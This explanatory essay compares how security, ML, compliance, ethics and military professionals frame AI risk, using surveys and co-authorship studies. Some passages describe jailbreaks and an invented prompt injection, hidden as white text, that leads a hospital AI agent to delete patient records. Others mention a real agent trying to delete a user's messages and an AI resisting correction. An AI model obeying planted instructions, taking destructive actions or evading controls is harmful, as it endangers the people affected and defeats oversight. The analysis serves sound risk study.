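# How Professional Backgrounds Shape the Way Communities Frame AI Risk

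## Five professions and how each describes AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, either because they fail or because someone misuses or attacks them. People use the term for harms ranging from an unfairly refused loan to human extinction. Computer security specialists, machine learning researchers, compliance officers, ethicists and military officers all work on AI risk, using methods that each group developed for other purposes, such as defending networks or passing audits. They also use some of the same words, especially "safety", to mean different things.

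At least some of this probably affects what governments and companies do about AI, but the effect is hard to show in a particular case because money or politics could usually explain the same decision. The terms "frame" and "threat model" help to state the question clearly.

### Frames and threat models

The sociologist Erving Goffman made "frame" a term of social science in *Frame Analysis* (1974). As Lynn Eden explains in *Response to My Critics* (2006), Goffman's frames are shared definitions of a situation, including what is happening, who plays which role and how to behave. People rely on them to greet a passing couple or pull out into traffic. Eden, a sociologist who studies military organisations, adds an example from an officer's briefing on a nuclear war plan. When a listener asked how many people the plan would kill, the officer answered, "What we're talking about here is counter-military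 operations", and carried on.

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, brought the idea into the study of news and politics. On this account, to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American politicians argued hard over whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first, but they did so within a single frame, and almost nobody proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced its readers.

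Entman's main illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when they said that 400 people would die under it. Eden points out that she is interested in a different effect. Kahneman and Tversky changed how the consequences looked after the options had been set, whereas a professional frame has its effect earlier, when people decide what the problem is and which options to consider.

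Eden calls her version the organisational frame, and she developed it to explain why American nuclear planners predicted blast damage in detail but left out fire. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden’s Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition, under which the frame determines what an organisation counts as a problem, how it represents the problem, which strategies it tries and what a solution has to satisfy. Weick (2005), reviewing the same book, describes how such a frame reinforces itself. A preferred way of defining problems leads people to do certain work, which builds skills and routines, and those routines make the original definition look more sensible than it did at the start. This can go wrong even when everyone is competent and honest. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, insists that she was writing about professionals whose attention to some problems undermined their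 ability to see others, not about heroes or scoundrels.

A profession's frame is its shared way of defining a problem, which determines what counts as a cause, as evidence and as a solution.

A threat model is narrower and more explicit. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) defines it as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. This is the security engineer's definition, and it assumes an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "non-adversarial threat model", which is nearly a contradiction under Rescorla's definition. In the wider sense now in use, a threat model states what could cause harm, by what means, to whom, and with what abilities and limits. The limits matter because no defence works against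 an opponent who can do anything. An engineer who calls a system secure means that it is secure against somebody who can, for instance, send it email but cannot log in to the server.

People write threat models down and argue about them. Frames mostly go unwritten, and they affect which threat models anyone thinks of writing.

### The five communities

In rough outline the professions compare as follows.

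| Community | What it fears | Unit of analysis | Characteristic words | Evidence it accepts | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | An intelligent opponent who takes over, robs or disables a system | The system and its vulnerabilities | attacker, exploit, attack surface, privilege | A working attack | Patches, limits on access, layers of defence |
| Machine learning research | A model that errs in new conditions or learns the wrong objective | The model and its training | robustness, distribution shift, alignment, benchmark | Measured results from experiments | A new training method, better data, further evaluation |
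| Compliance | A breach of law, standard or policy that the organisation cannot account for | The organisation and its procedures | control, risk register, finding, assurance | Documents, logs, audit results | Policies, controls, staff training, audits |
| AI ethics | Unfair or unaccountable treatment, above all of people with little power | The people affected and the institution that decides about them | bias, accountability, consent, power | Unequal outcomes, testimony, legal and moral argument | Rights to an explanation and an appeal, redesign, refusal to deploy |
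| The military | Failure of the mission, advantage to the enemy, loss of control over force | The mission and the chain of command | adversary, reliability, commander, doctrine | Trials, exercises, operational experience | Testing, rules of use, human authorisation |

Real people fit these descriptions loosely, and surveys have begun to measure how loosely.

AI safety is a mixed community rather than a profession, so it is not on the list. Its members are machine learning researchers, philosophers and forecasters worried about AI systems that fail or pursue unintended goals. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its prominent supporters, along with philanthropists and research centres concerned with existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent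 and severe loss of humanity's prospects). To agree about dangers that had not yet appeared, the community relied on forecasts, which in practice meant asking eminent technical researchers when AI would reach a given ability.

Dean and colleagues compare this with two neighbouring fields. In fair machine learning, the technical wing of AI ethics, computer scientists debate with lawyers and social scientists, and ideally with the people exposed to a system's harms. Engineers who design robots and vehicles to operate around people follow a practice inherited from aerospace. They agree on a specification, certify against it and rarely reopen the debate. Dean and colleagues apply all three approaches to a consumer drone. The engineers compute whether the drone could ever reach a position in which it hits someone. AI safety researchers look further ahead, to swarms of drones whose goals depart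 from human ones, and want to rule that out before deployment. Fairness researchers ask whom the camera identifies and how often it misidentifies them, and they may conclude that nobody should use the drone for surveillance.

The comparison dates from 2021, before AI safety had its own conference, and does not cover security, compliance or the military. The people who made it also fit more than one of its categories. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, the second author, was then at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, an AI safety laboratory, and a cybersecurity centre funded the work. Among Qi's co-authors, Bo Li thanks the National Science Foundation, NASA, Amazon, eBay and a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A job title or a grant is therefore weak evidence of how someone thinks about AI risk.

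### Safety and security

The best-documented difference between these communities is between safety and security. According to Qi and colleagues, safety work protects the world from harm caused by a system, while security work protects the system from malicious people who try to break or exploit it. Airlines have long divided their work this way. Safety experts handle maintenance standards and flight procedures, while security experts handle passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors.

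*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) emphasizes intent, using the example of Alice sending Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch random errors, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob computes again and compares. This doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a new checksum for the altered text. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve doesn't have, even though the damage to the message could be the same as from noise.

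The mathematics differs in the same way. Someone who wants fewer accidents can treat inputs as draws from a distribution *D* of ordinary use, and choose the model's parameters *θ* so that the average loss *L* is small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)]$$

Someone who expects an opponent has to assume that the opponent chooses the input, from whatever set *A* of inputs lies within reach:

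$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{x\in A}\ L(\theta,x)$$

The threat model specifies *A*. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses barely changes the average in the first formula, but it can determine the result of the second. As Qi and colleagues note, an attacker who controls what triggers the failure can cause it every time.

Safety researchers therefore count a 90% reduction in harmful answers as progress, while security researchers tend to regard a guardrail as broken once someone finds one reliable way around it. Qi and colleagues use this difference to explain a dispute about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Critics argued that the bomb-making advice obtained this way was too naive and impractical to cause harm. To a security researcher, the quality of the advice doesn't matter, because the guardrail was a property of the system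 and someone broke it. Qi and colleagues think this attitude will prove useful as models become more capable and the advice improves. That expectation is reasonable, but it does not show that any given jailbreak was dangerous when someone found it.

Qi and colleagues use medical devices as evidence that labeling a risk "safety" or "security" changes what people do. A safety rule already required American manufacturers to manage the risks of their products, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress legislated in 2022. That could be because people who hear "safety" do not think of attackers, but it is equally consistent with manufacturers knowing about attackers and preferring not to pay for protection. Qi and colleagues also counted 299 occurrences of "safety" and five of "security" in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model,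 with none of the five about attacks on AI. This evidence is weaker because developers can discuss hostile users at length under the heading of safety, which a word count would miss.

The distinction also breaks down in several places, usually because of intent. Rescorla describes users who respond to an unjustified refusal by trying again with "I will get fired if you don't help". They are bypassing a control, possibly without knowing it exists. Other people send a chatbot provocative messages for fun, as they did with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

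Deliberate misuse is even harder to classify. When a criminal gets malware from a model, Qi and colleagues' test of what needs protecting makes it a safety matter, because the harm falls on the outside world, while their test of who causes the trouble makes it a security matter. They assign it to both fields. Lin and colleagues also place misuse where the two fields overlap. They classify prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, as a security problem, but they add that a model is easier to attack this way if it is too trusting, which they consider an alignment flaw.

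Qi and colleagues classify an AI system that resists correction as a safety problem, because no human attacker is involved. But if such a system did look for ways around its controls, average performance on ordinary inputs would be a poor test of it, and security's habit of planning for the worst case would suit the problem better.

Writers also use "safety" and "security" inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues observe, while some security writers treat safety as a branch of security. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), which Qi and colleagues expect to cause misunderstandings in negotiations on AI. American officials had to spell out the same difference when they considered sharing nuclear techniques abroad, because they could share safety methods fairly freely,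 but sharing security methods might expose weaknesses in their own systems.

A workable convention is to use "AI safety" for preventing harm from systems that fail or pursue unintended goals, and "AI security" for preventing harm by an adversary who attacks an AI system or uses one to attack. Governments often use "safety" for both.

### One night in a hospital

All five frames can be applied to the same invented case. A hospital gives an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, access to its referral inbox and patient records so it can match letters to patients and merge duplicate files. One night, an email arrives that looks like a referral. Below the visible text, the sender has written in white on a white background that 400 listed records are duplicates and that the agent should delete them. The agent deletes them. The next morning, a doctor looks up a patient's drug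 allergies and finds none listed.

The hospital's security team calls this a prompt injection attack. It blames the sender first, then whoever allowed a program that reads strangers' email to delete records. The team would remove that permission, restore the records from backup and look for other ways outside text can reach the agent.

A machine learning researcher sees a model that failed to distinguish the text it was meant to process from the instructions it was meant to follow. Some researchers would call this a robustness failure, and others would call it misalignment because the agent did something neither its developer nor the hospital intended. Both groups would trace the fault to training and try to fix it there, by adding more examples of planted instructions and then running a benchmark to see whether the new model follows them less often.

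The compliance officer sees the night's event as a control failure and quite possibly a breach that the hospital must report. She asks who approved the agent's access, whether anyone assessed the risk, and who is responsible for deletions under the supplier's contract. She blames the person who owned the missing control, and her remedy is an approval procedure with a log that an auditor can check next year.

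An ethicist begins with the 400 patients. Nobody asked them whether software should handle their files, and the loss harms some more than others. For example, a patient with a long illness and poor English cannot easily rebuild a medical history from memory. The ethicist thinks the hospital's management and its supplier saved money by shifting a risk onto people who had no say. The ethicist would want the patients to be informed, compensated and given a say in whether the hospital uses the agent again.

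A military officer would first ask whether this was a hostile act, who was behind it, and whether other hospitals should expect the same. The officer would then ask who let a machine take an irreversible step without a human decision, outside the conditions in which anyone had tested it, and would hold that person responsible alongside the attacker. The officer would recommend a rule that a named person must authorise deletions, and a drill for running the wards on paper.

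These accounts agree on the facts, but the choice between them matters when the hospital can afford only one repair this year and when liability is in dispute. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company with no guardrails could be liable for harm its model causes, whereas a company that followed best practice might avoid liability if an attacker bypassed its guardrails, because the attack could break the legal link between the company and the harm. The agent's supplier therefore has a financial reason to describe what happened as an attack, while the patients' lawyers have a financial reason to describe it as a product defect.

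Rescorla reports a real incident, involving no attacker, in which a Meta employee's agent tried to delete all her messages. The employee herself worked on safety and alignment. If the hospital's agent had done the same, the security team would have had no culprit to identify and the officer no hostile act to describe, but the other three accounts would hardly change. A filter that catches white text on a white background would be an obvious patch after the original attack, but it would do nothing when there is no attacker. Rescorla advises assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, which applies in both cases. Security engineers would recognise this as their own principle of giving a program no more power than it needs.

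### Where the differences could come from

Suppose the professions really do differ in this way. At least five things could be responsible.

- Who enters the profession. People who like taking systems apart may choose security, and people angry about discrimination may choose ethics, so that a field collects members who already shared its frame.
- Training. Dean and colleagues point to textbooks, advisors and journals. Hughes thinks that education and professional values bias science-minded experts towards whatever they can quantify.
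- Employers' incentives. A security chief answers for breaches and a compliance officer for failed audits, whatever either of them privately thinks about the future of AI.
- Colleagues. A researcher who has to persuade eminent computer scientists will learn to argue differently from one who has to persuade lawyers and community groups.
- Who pays. The National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", while DARPA ran a programme for exactly that research.

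Each of these causes would produce different evidence. If the difference comes from who enters each profession, students of security and of ethics should already disagree in their first week. If it comes from training, they should start with similar views and diverge as they study. If employers shape views, some people should change their minds after changing jobs. If funders do, research topics should shift when funding shifts, or existing work should be relabelled to fit. In practice, these causes are hard to separate. Eden's account starts with an organisation's history and goals, which determine whom it recruits, and by the time the recruits have built their own routines, it is difficult to say which came first.

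The direction of influence matters for anyone who claims that a frame shaped a decision about AI. They have to show who set the frame, because a profession can be large and vocal without having been present when it was set. They also have to show what people then funded or required, by pointing to a budget line, a rule or a contract, since a change of vocabulary alone may have had no effect. Finally, they have to show what people left out. Every programme leaves out nearly everything, so the omission has to be something that informed people at the time could have included.

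Something other than professional background may explain the result. Hughes, responding to Eden's work, suggested that the planners ignored fire because they found it too horrible to contemplate or feared that the public would. Eden had considered this and found no sign of such feelings among the people who did the calculations, though she allowed that research on higher-ranking officers might find some. With AI, the usual alternative explanations are money, politics and missing evidence. A funder may pass over a risk because nobody has yet shown that it exists, and an agency may change its programme because a new government told it to. If either reason would have led to the same decision anyway, the professional background of the people involved explains little.

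## What surveys and co-authorship data show about professional differences

Several research teams have tried to measure how much groups of AI experts disagree about risk. They found large gaps between groups of people who chose to work on a particular danger, but fairly small gaps between groups defined by type of employer. These results are hard to use as evidence about professions, because people who join an AI safety programme have usually already decided that AI might be dangerous, so being a member is nearly the same as holding that opinion.

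### Safety researchers compared with academics and industry staff

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that someone gives to an AI-caused catastrophe.) Most people on the survey's mailing list had published at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and about one in ten people on the list replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

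| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
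| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

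Academics and industry staff differ by less than half a point on every statement. The safety researchers differ from the academics by at least one point on five statements, and the largest gap, 1.70 points, is over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. All three groups reject the idea that safety work wastes time, and industry staff reject it most firmly.

Field finds that these answers cluster into two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. But many respondents didn't fit neatly into either. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements.

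Only seven people in the safety group seem to have rated the statements. The group made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, but each of its averages is a whole number of sevenths (1.86 is 13/7). The industry averages fit 14 people in the same way. With only seven people, a gap of half a point could easily be luck. The gap of 1.70 is probably not luck, because it is about three and a half times the size that chance would typically produce if answers vary as much within each group as they do in the whole sample.

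A bigger worry is that most of the seven safety researchers had taken part in the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and in which Field carried it out. People who get into the same fellowship may well resemble each other more than they resemble safety researchers at a large company or in a government.

The survey also asked how well respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Overall, 63% had never heard the term or had heard it but knew nothing more about it. Among academics, the share was 70%. Field's summary gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of the term, but that figure covers only those who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it.

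Field suggests on this basis that doubts about catastrophic risk may come from not having read the safety literature. The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read about it. Also, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what the term means, so at least 14% of the sample held something like the idea without knowing the term.

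### The worst worry and the probability of catastrophe

In a much larger survey, few AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a survey sent in June and July 2024 to nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk got 3.4%, which the paper reports as 3%.

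The year before, the research group AI Impacts had asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

Both results can be right. A researcher might think there is a one in ten chance that AI eventually kills everyone, and also be sure that forged videos are distorting an election this month. Her probability estimate would put her in the 40%, but if asked what worries her most, she may well write "fake videos" and so not be among the 3%. People can give only one answer to the open question, so a risk that everyone ranks second is never counted. Their answers also reflect only what comes to mind unprompted, whereas a question about extinction raises the subject with people who may never have estimated its probability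 before.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how answers were sorted. O'Donovan and colleagues have separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding all of these to existential risk gives 12% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would be more than the share for malicious use, but other categories can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned people using AI badly or too much. Existential risk is a minority worry at either 3% or 12%.

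Each team asked the question that its own field would consider sensible. AI Impacts, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as focused on existential risk, treated AI researchers as forecasters in its survey, in keeping with the AI safety community's habit of asking eminent technical people what will happen and when. O'Donovan and colleagues work in a university department of science and technology studies, where social scientists examine how research communities operate. Their discipline led them to expect that the people closest to a technology would be less certain about it than people one step removed. They object to treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, so they asked researchers about their worries and compared the answers with those of the British public.

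They also call the 3% a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on speculative, long-term risks, and take it as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. But a question about respondents' worst worry doesn't measure whether they see AI that way, and 51% in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable. Field's survey is slanted in the other direction. It tests respondents on terms from the safety literature and machine learning courses but on none from ethics or security, and Field then describes the knowledge they lack as "AI safety literacy".

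Of the respondents to the larger survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the rest in companies or government. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected these settings to matter, and they report differences between companies and universities. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI. They named hype as their main worry more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), and practically none of them named the environment, compared with 2% in universities. There was no real difference on whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's text and images (43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics said yes), and no significant difference over how AI affects different parts of society.

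Some of these small gaps are probably noise. With 51 categories and five ways of dividing up the respondents, there were up to 255 comparisons, and about a dozen of those would look statistically significant by chance. The difference over hype is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents' views on AGI divided them more on this worry than their employers did. Hype was named by 10% of those who doubted that AGI is inevitable, compared with 2% of those who believed it.

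The gap between researchers and the public is wider still. Only 9% of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Yet both groups, given a list of possible harms, chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers differed in being more optimistic about the benefits. This could be because they know the technology, because their careers depend on it, or because they were already keen on it when they entered the field.

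### Experts who rate their own subject

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) assembled a panel of 272 people who already worked on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

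On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. AI systems with dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

Each expert rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise, so the group of raters differed from risk to risk, ranging in size from 34 to 163. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, and it was one of only five risks that stayed above 10% when the panel assumed sensible, affordable precautions. Those 34 people may know something that the others don't. It is also possible that people who specialise in a danger tend to find it serious, which would distort a ranking of risks rated by different specialists. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may have had heightened concern about their own areas.

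A separate question avoided this problem by showing every panel member all 24 risks and asking them to pick up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Some risks ranked very differently on the two lists, such as overreliance on AI, which came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Both the question and the people answering it had changed, so nobody can tell from the lists which change caused these differences.

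Despite its size, the study is of limited use for comparing professions. Saeri and colleagues describe the panel by region, gender, type of organisation and area of expertise, but they do not report how answers differed between lawyers, engineers and security specialists, or between employers. The data are public, but of the 227 people who named their type of organisation, only 12 worked in government and nine in companies developing the most advanced AI, so a comparison by employer would rely on very few people. The Delphi method also makes professional differences harder to find, because showing experts each other's reasons is meant to remove some of their disagreement. A comparison would be better based on the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing those reasons.

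Some disagreements in the published comments seem to reflect the experts' professions. On discrimination, one expert argued that holding developers responsible for biased outputs is like holding knife manufacturers responsible for stabbings, and that the result would be blunt knives. Another complained that the survey had no proper category for someone refused a loan by a biased system. Saeri and colleagues removed all identifying details, so attributing the first comment to an engineer and the second to an ethicist would be guesswork.

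The panel's composition may have affected one of the main results. The panel assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and standards bodies. About 69% of those who named an employer type worked in universities or other research organisations, so most panel members were assigning responsibility to groups other than their own. They could easily be right, since developers control the models, but a panel full of developers and officials might have divided the responsibility differently.

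### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship measures behaviour, so it avoids some of the problems with survey questions. Safety and ethics researchers have argued publicly about whose risks deserve attention. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate the two groups are. They selected 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations link authors from the same group.

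Roytburg and Miller defined the groups by keyword, using lists they wrote of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. A paper's score is the share of the listed terms it contains that are safety terms, so 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics and anything in between means mixed. An author's score combines the scores of their papers. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, but among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51.0% were mixed, 27.0% were purely safety and 22.0% were purely ethics.

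Half the authors work on both sides, yet 83.1% of collaborations stay within one side. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the safety side's links and 68.2% of the ethics side's links are internal, which helps show how the two figures fit together. If 100 links run between the sides, the safety side must have about 277 internal links and the ethics side about 214. That makes 491 internal links out of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published figure. The calculation therefore includes only two groups, and authors who work on both sides are not counted as a third.

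The 83.1% rate of same-group collaboration must include mixed authors, each counted as belonging to one side. Co-authors both inherit their paper's score, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have shared a paper in this collection. A network of only pure authors would therefore show 100% same-group collaboration. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that description doesn't fit their own definitions.

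The inherited scores cause a further problem, because a shared paper both links two authors and pushes their labels in the same direction. If researchers had two papers each, chose their co-authors at random, and decided both paper topics and tied labels by coin toss, any two co-authors would share a label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody preferred their own camp. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, which gives a misleadingly low baseline because it removes this built-in similarity along with any real preference. A fairer test would leave out the paper that links two authors when labelling them.

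Other measurements in the study point to a weaker separation. The average ethics author is connected to 16.9% of safety authors through chains of up to five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% if labels were assigned at random. But that author is connected to only 15.0% of other ethics authors, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this dependence comes from the dominance of a few prolific authors and would appear however one divided the network.

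The keyword lists are also a source of error. When Roytburg and Miller tried them on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list had a false positive rate of 41.3% and the ethics list one of 56%. They therefore had a language model remove irrelevant papers, and its decisions matched those of human readers more than 90% of the time. This dealt with the irrelevant papers, but each remaining paper's position between safety and ethics still depends on keyword counts. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could score as half a safety paper. "Prompt injection" is also on the safety list, though security specialists would consider it a security term.

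The 51% figure does not prove that half of these researchers move freely between the camps. Noisy labels would make some authors look mixed by mistake, and so would having more papers, which gives an author more chances to use a word from the other list. The data do show fairly clearly that individual papers fall on one side more often than the people who write them do. Nearly everyone in the collection publishes at computer science conferences, so the division is within a single profession.

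### What opposing experts disagree about

More evidence might bring an engineer and an ethicist together if they disagree about forecasts, but it won't if they disagree about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-form interview series that often covers AI. They used language models to break each guest's argument into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements, including steps the guest had left unstated. The models then compared the arguments of optimists and pessimists on the same topic and identified where they became incompatible.

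On existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements concerned cause and effect and 25.7% concerned forecasts. Both shares were well above what one would expect from how often guests made such claims. Value judgements accounted for 11.1% and current facts for 19.0%, both below expectation. Forecasts played an even larger part in disputes about jobs. Values and definitions seemed to matter more than expected only in arguments about AI companionship, where the sample was too small to rule out chance.

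Two computer scientists give the clearest example of disagreement within a discipline. According to Field, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. In the comparison by Koçak and colleagues, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a rogue one, and whether the long history of inventing countermeasures to new technologies applies when the first failure might leave no chance to recover.

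Two doctoral students checked how well the models had extracted the arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They did not check the later step, in which the models sorted the disagreements into types, so the percentages warrant more caution than the extraction. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic, even on the same topic. This agrees with the finding that company researchers think the public worries too much, though the podcast guests were all invited by one host and are not a random sample of any profession.

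The method compares people who are discussing the same topic, so it can't show how professional frames influence the choice of topic, which is where they should matter most. One pairing was the economist Paul Krugman, who thinks that current automation is no different in kind from earlier waves, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who thinks that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models classified the two conclusions as incompatible but found no premise on which the arguments conflicted. Krugman was arguing about how fast automation destroys jobs, and Ng about which problems deserve attention. Koçak and colleagues recorded the pair as having no specific point of divergence, so it was left out of the percentages. Even if such a count attributes few disagreements to values, people may still differ deeply over what they should be discussing.

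### Selection and training

None of this yet shows that a profession changes anyone's mind. Let *Y*ₛ be the score that a person would give to a statement after a career in AI safety, and *Y*ₐ the score that the same person would give after a career in ordinary academic machine learning. Let *S* and *A* stand for the people who in fact chose each career. The gap that a survey measures is then the sum of two parts:

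$$E[Y_s\mid S]-E[Y_a\mid A]=\underbrace{E[Y_s-Y_a\mid S]}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{E[Y_a\mid S]-E[Y_a\mid A]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Part of the gap in opinion between safety researchers and other machine learning researchers comes from training, meaning the effects of teaching, colleagues and everything else that came with the job. The rest is selection, the difference that would have existed anyway. Separating the two requires *E*[*Y*ₐ | *S*], the average opinion that safety researchers would have held if they had stayed in ordinary machine learning, which surveys can't measure. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27. If the safety researchers would have averaged 1.57 in any career, the whole gap is selection, and if they would have averaged 3.27 in ordinary machine learning, it is all training. The survey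 results are consistent with both cases and with everything in between.

Selection presumably explains a good part of this gap, because people seldom apply for an AI safety fellowship unless they are already worried about AI. But hardly anyone becomes a compliance officer because of their views on AI, so if compliance officers shared a distinctive view of it, their training and employers would be more likely explanations. None of these studies can show whether they do, because the samples identify company staff, academics and safety researchers as groups, but not compliance officers or soldiers.

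Field's survey included one experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random: a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a more general warning about technology by the technologist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Field reads this as a sign of stable worldviews. The result is also weak evidence against the survey's other suggestion, that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments.

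The experiment was a weak test of either idea. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed anything short of a large effect. Reading an excerpt for five minutes is also a poor substitute for a doctorate and ten years among colleagues who think alike. Koçak and colleagues point to a more demanding test by another team, in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked through their differences over several months and converged very little. That makes it less likely that the disagreement is a simple misunderstanding, but it doesn't show where the views came from. People who chose a field to match their beliefs could be as stubborn by mid-career as people who got their beliefs from their field.

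Following the same people over time would give stronger evidence. Someone could ask the researchers who answered the question about the worst worry in 2024 to answer it again, and see whether worry has fallen more among those who have since left a university for a company than among those who stayed. A simpler study could use the conference papers from 2020 to 2025. These include names and dates, so it should be possible to check whether authors change topic after their first paper with somebody from the other camp. This would at least show which came first, although a researcher who is already losing interest in one subject may look for co-authors in another.

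## Nuclear war planning and the neglect of fire damage

Throughout more than fifty years of American nuclear war planning, the people who calculated what a bomb would destroy counted blast damage and left out fire damage. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) uses declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct how this happened. The case is the best-documented precedent for the claim that a profession's frame, its shared way of defining a problem, can limit what a government knows about a danger. It also covers a much longer period than the surveys and co-authorship data, which span only a few years.

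### Blast and fire

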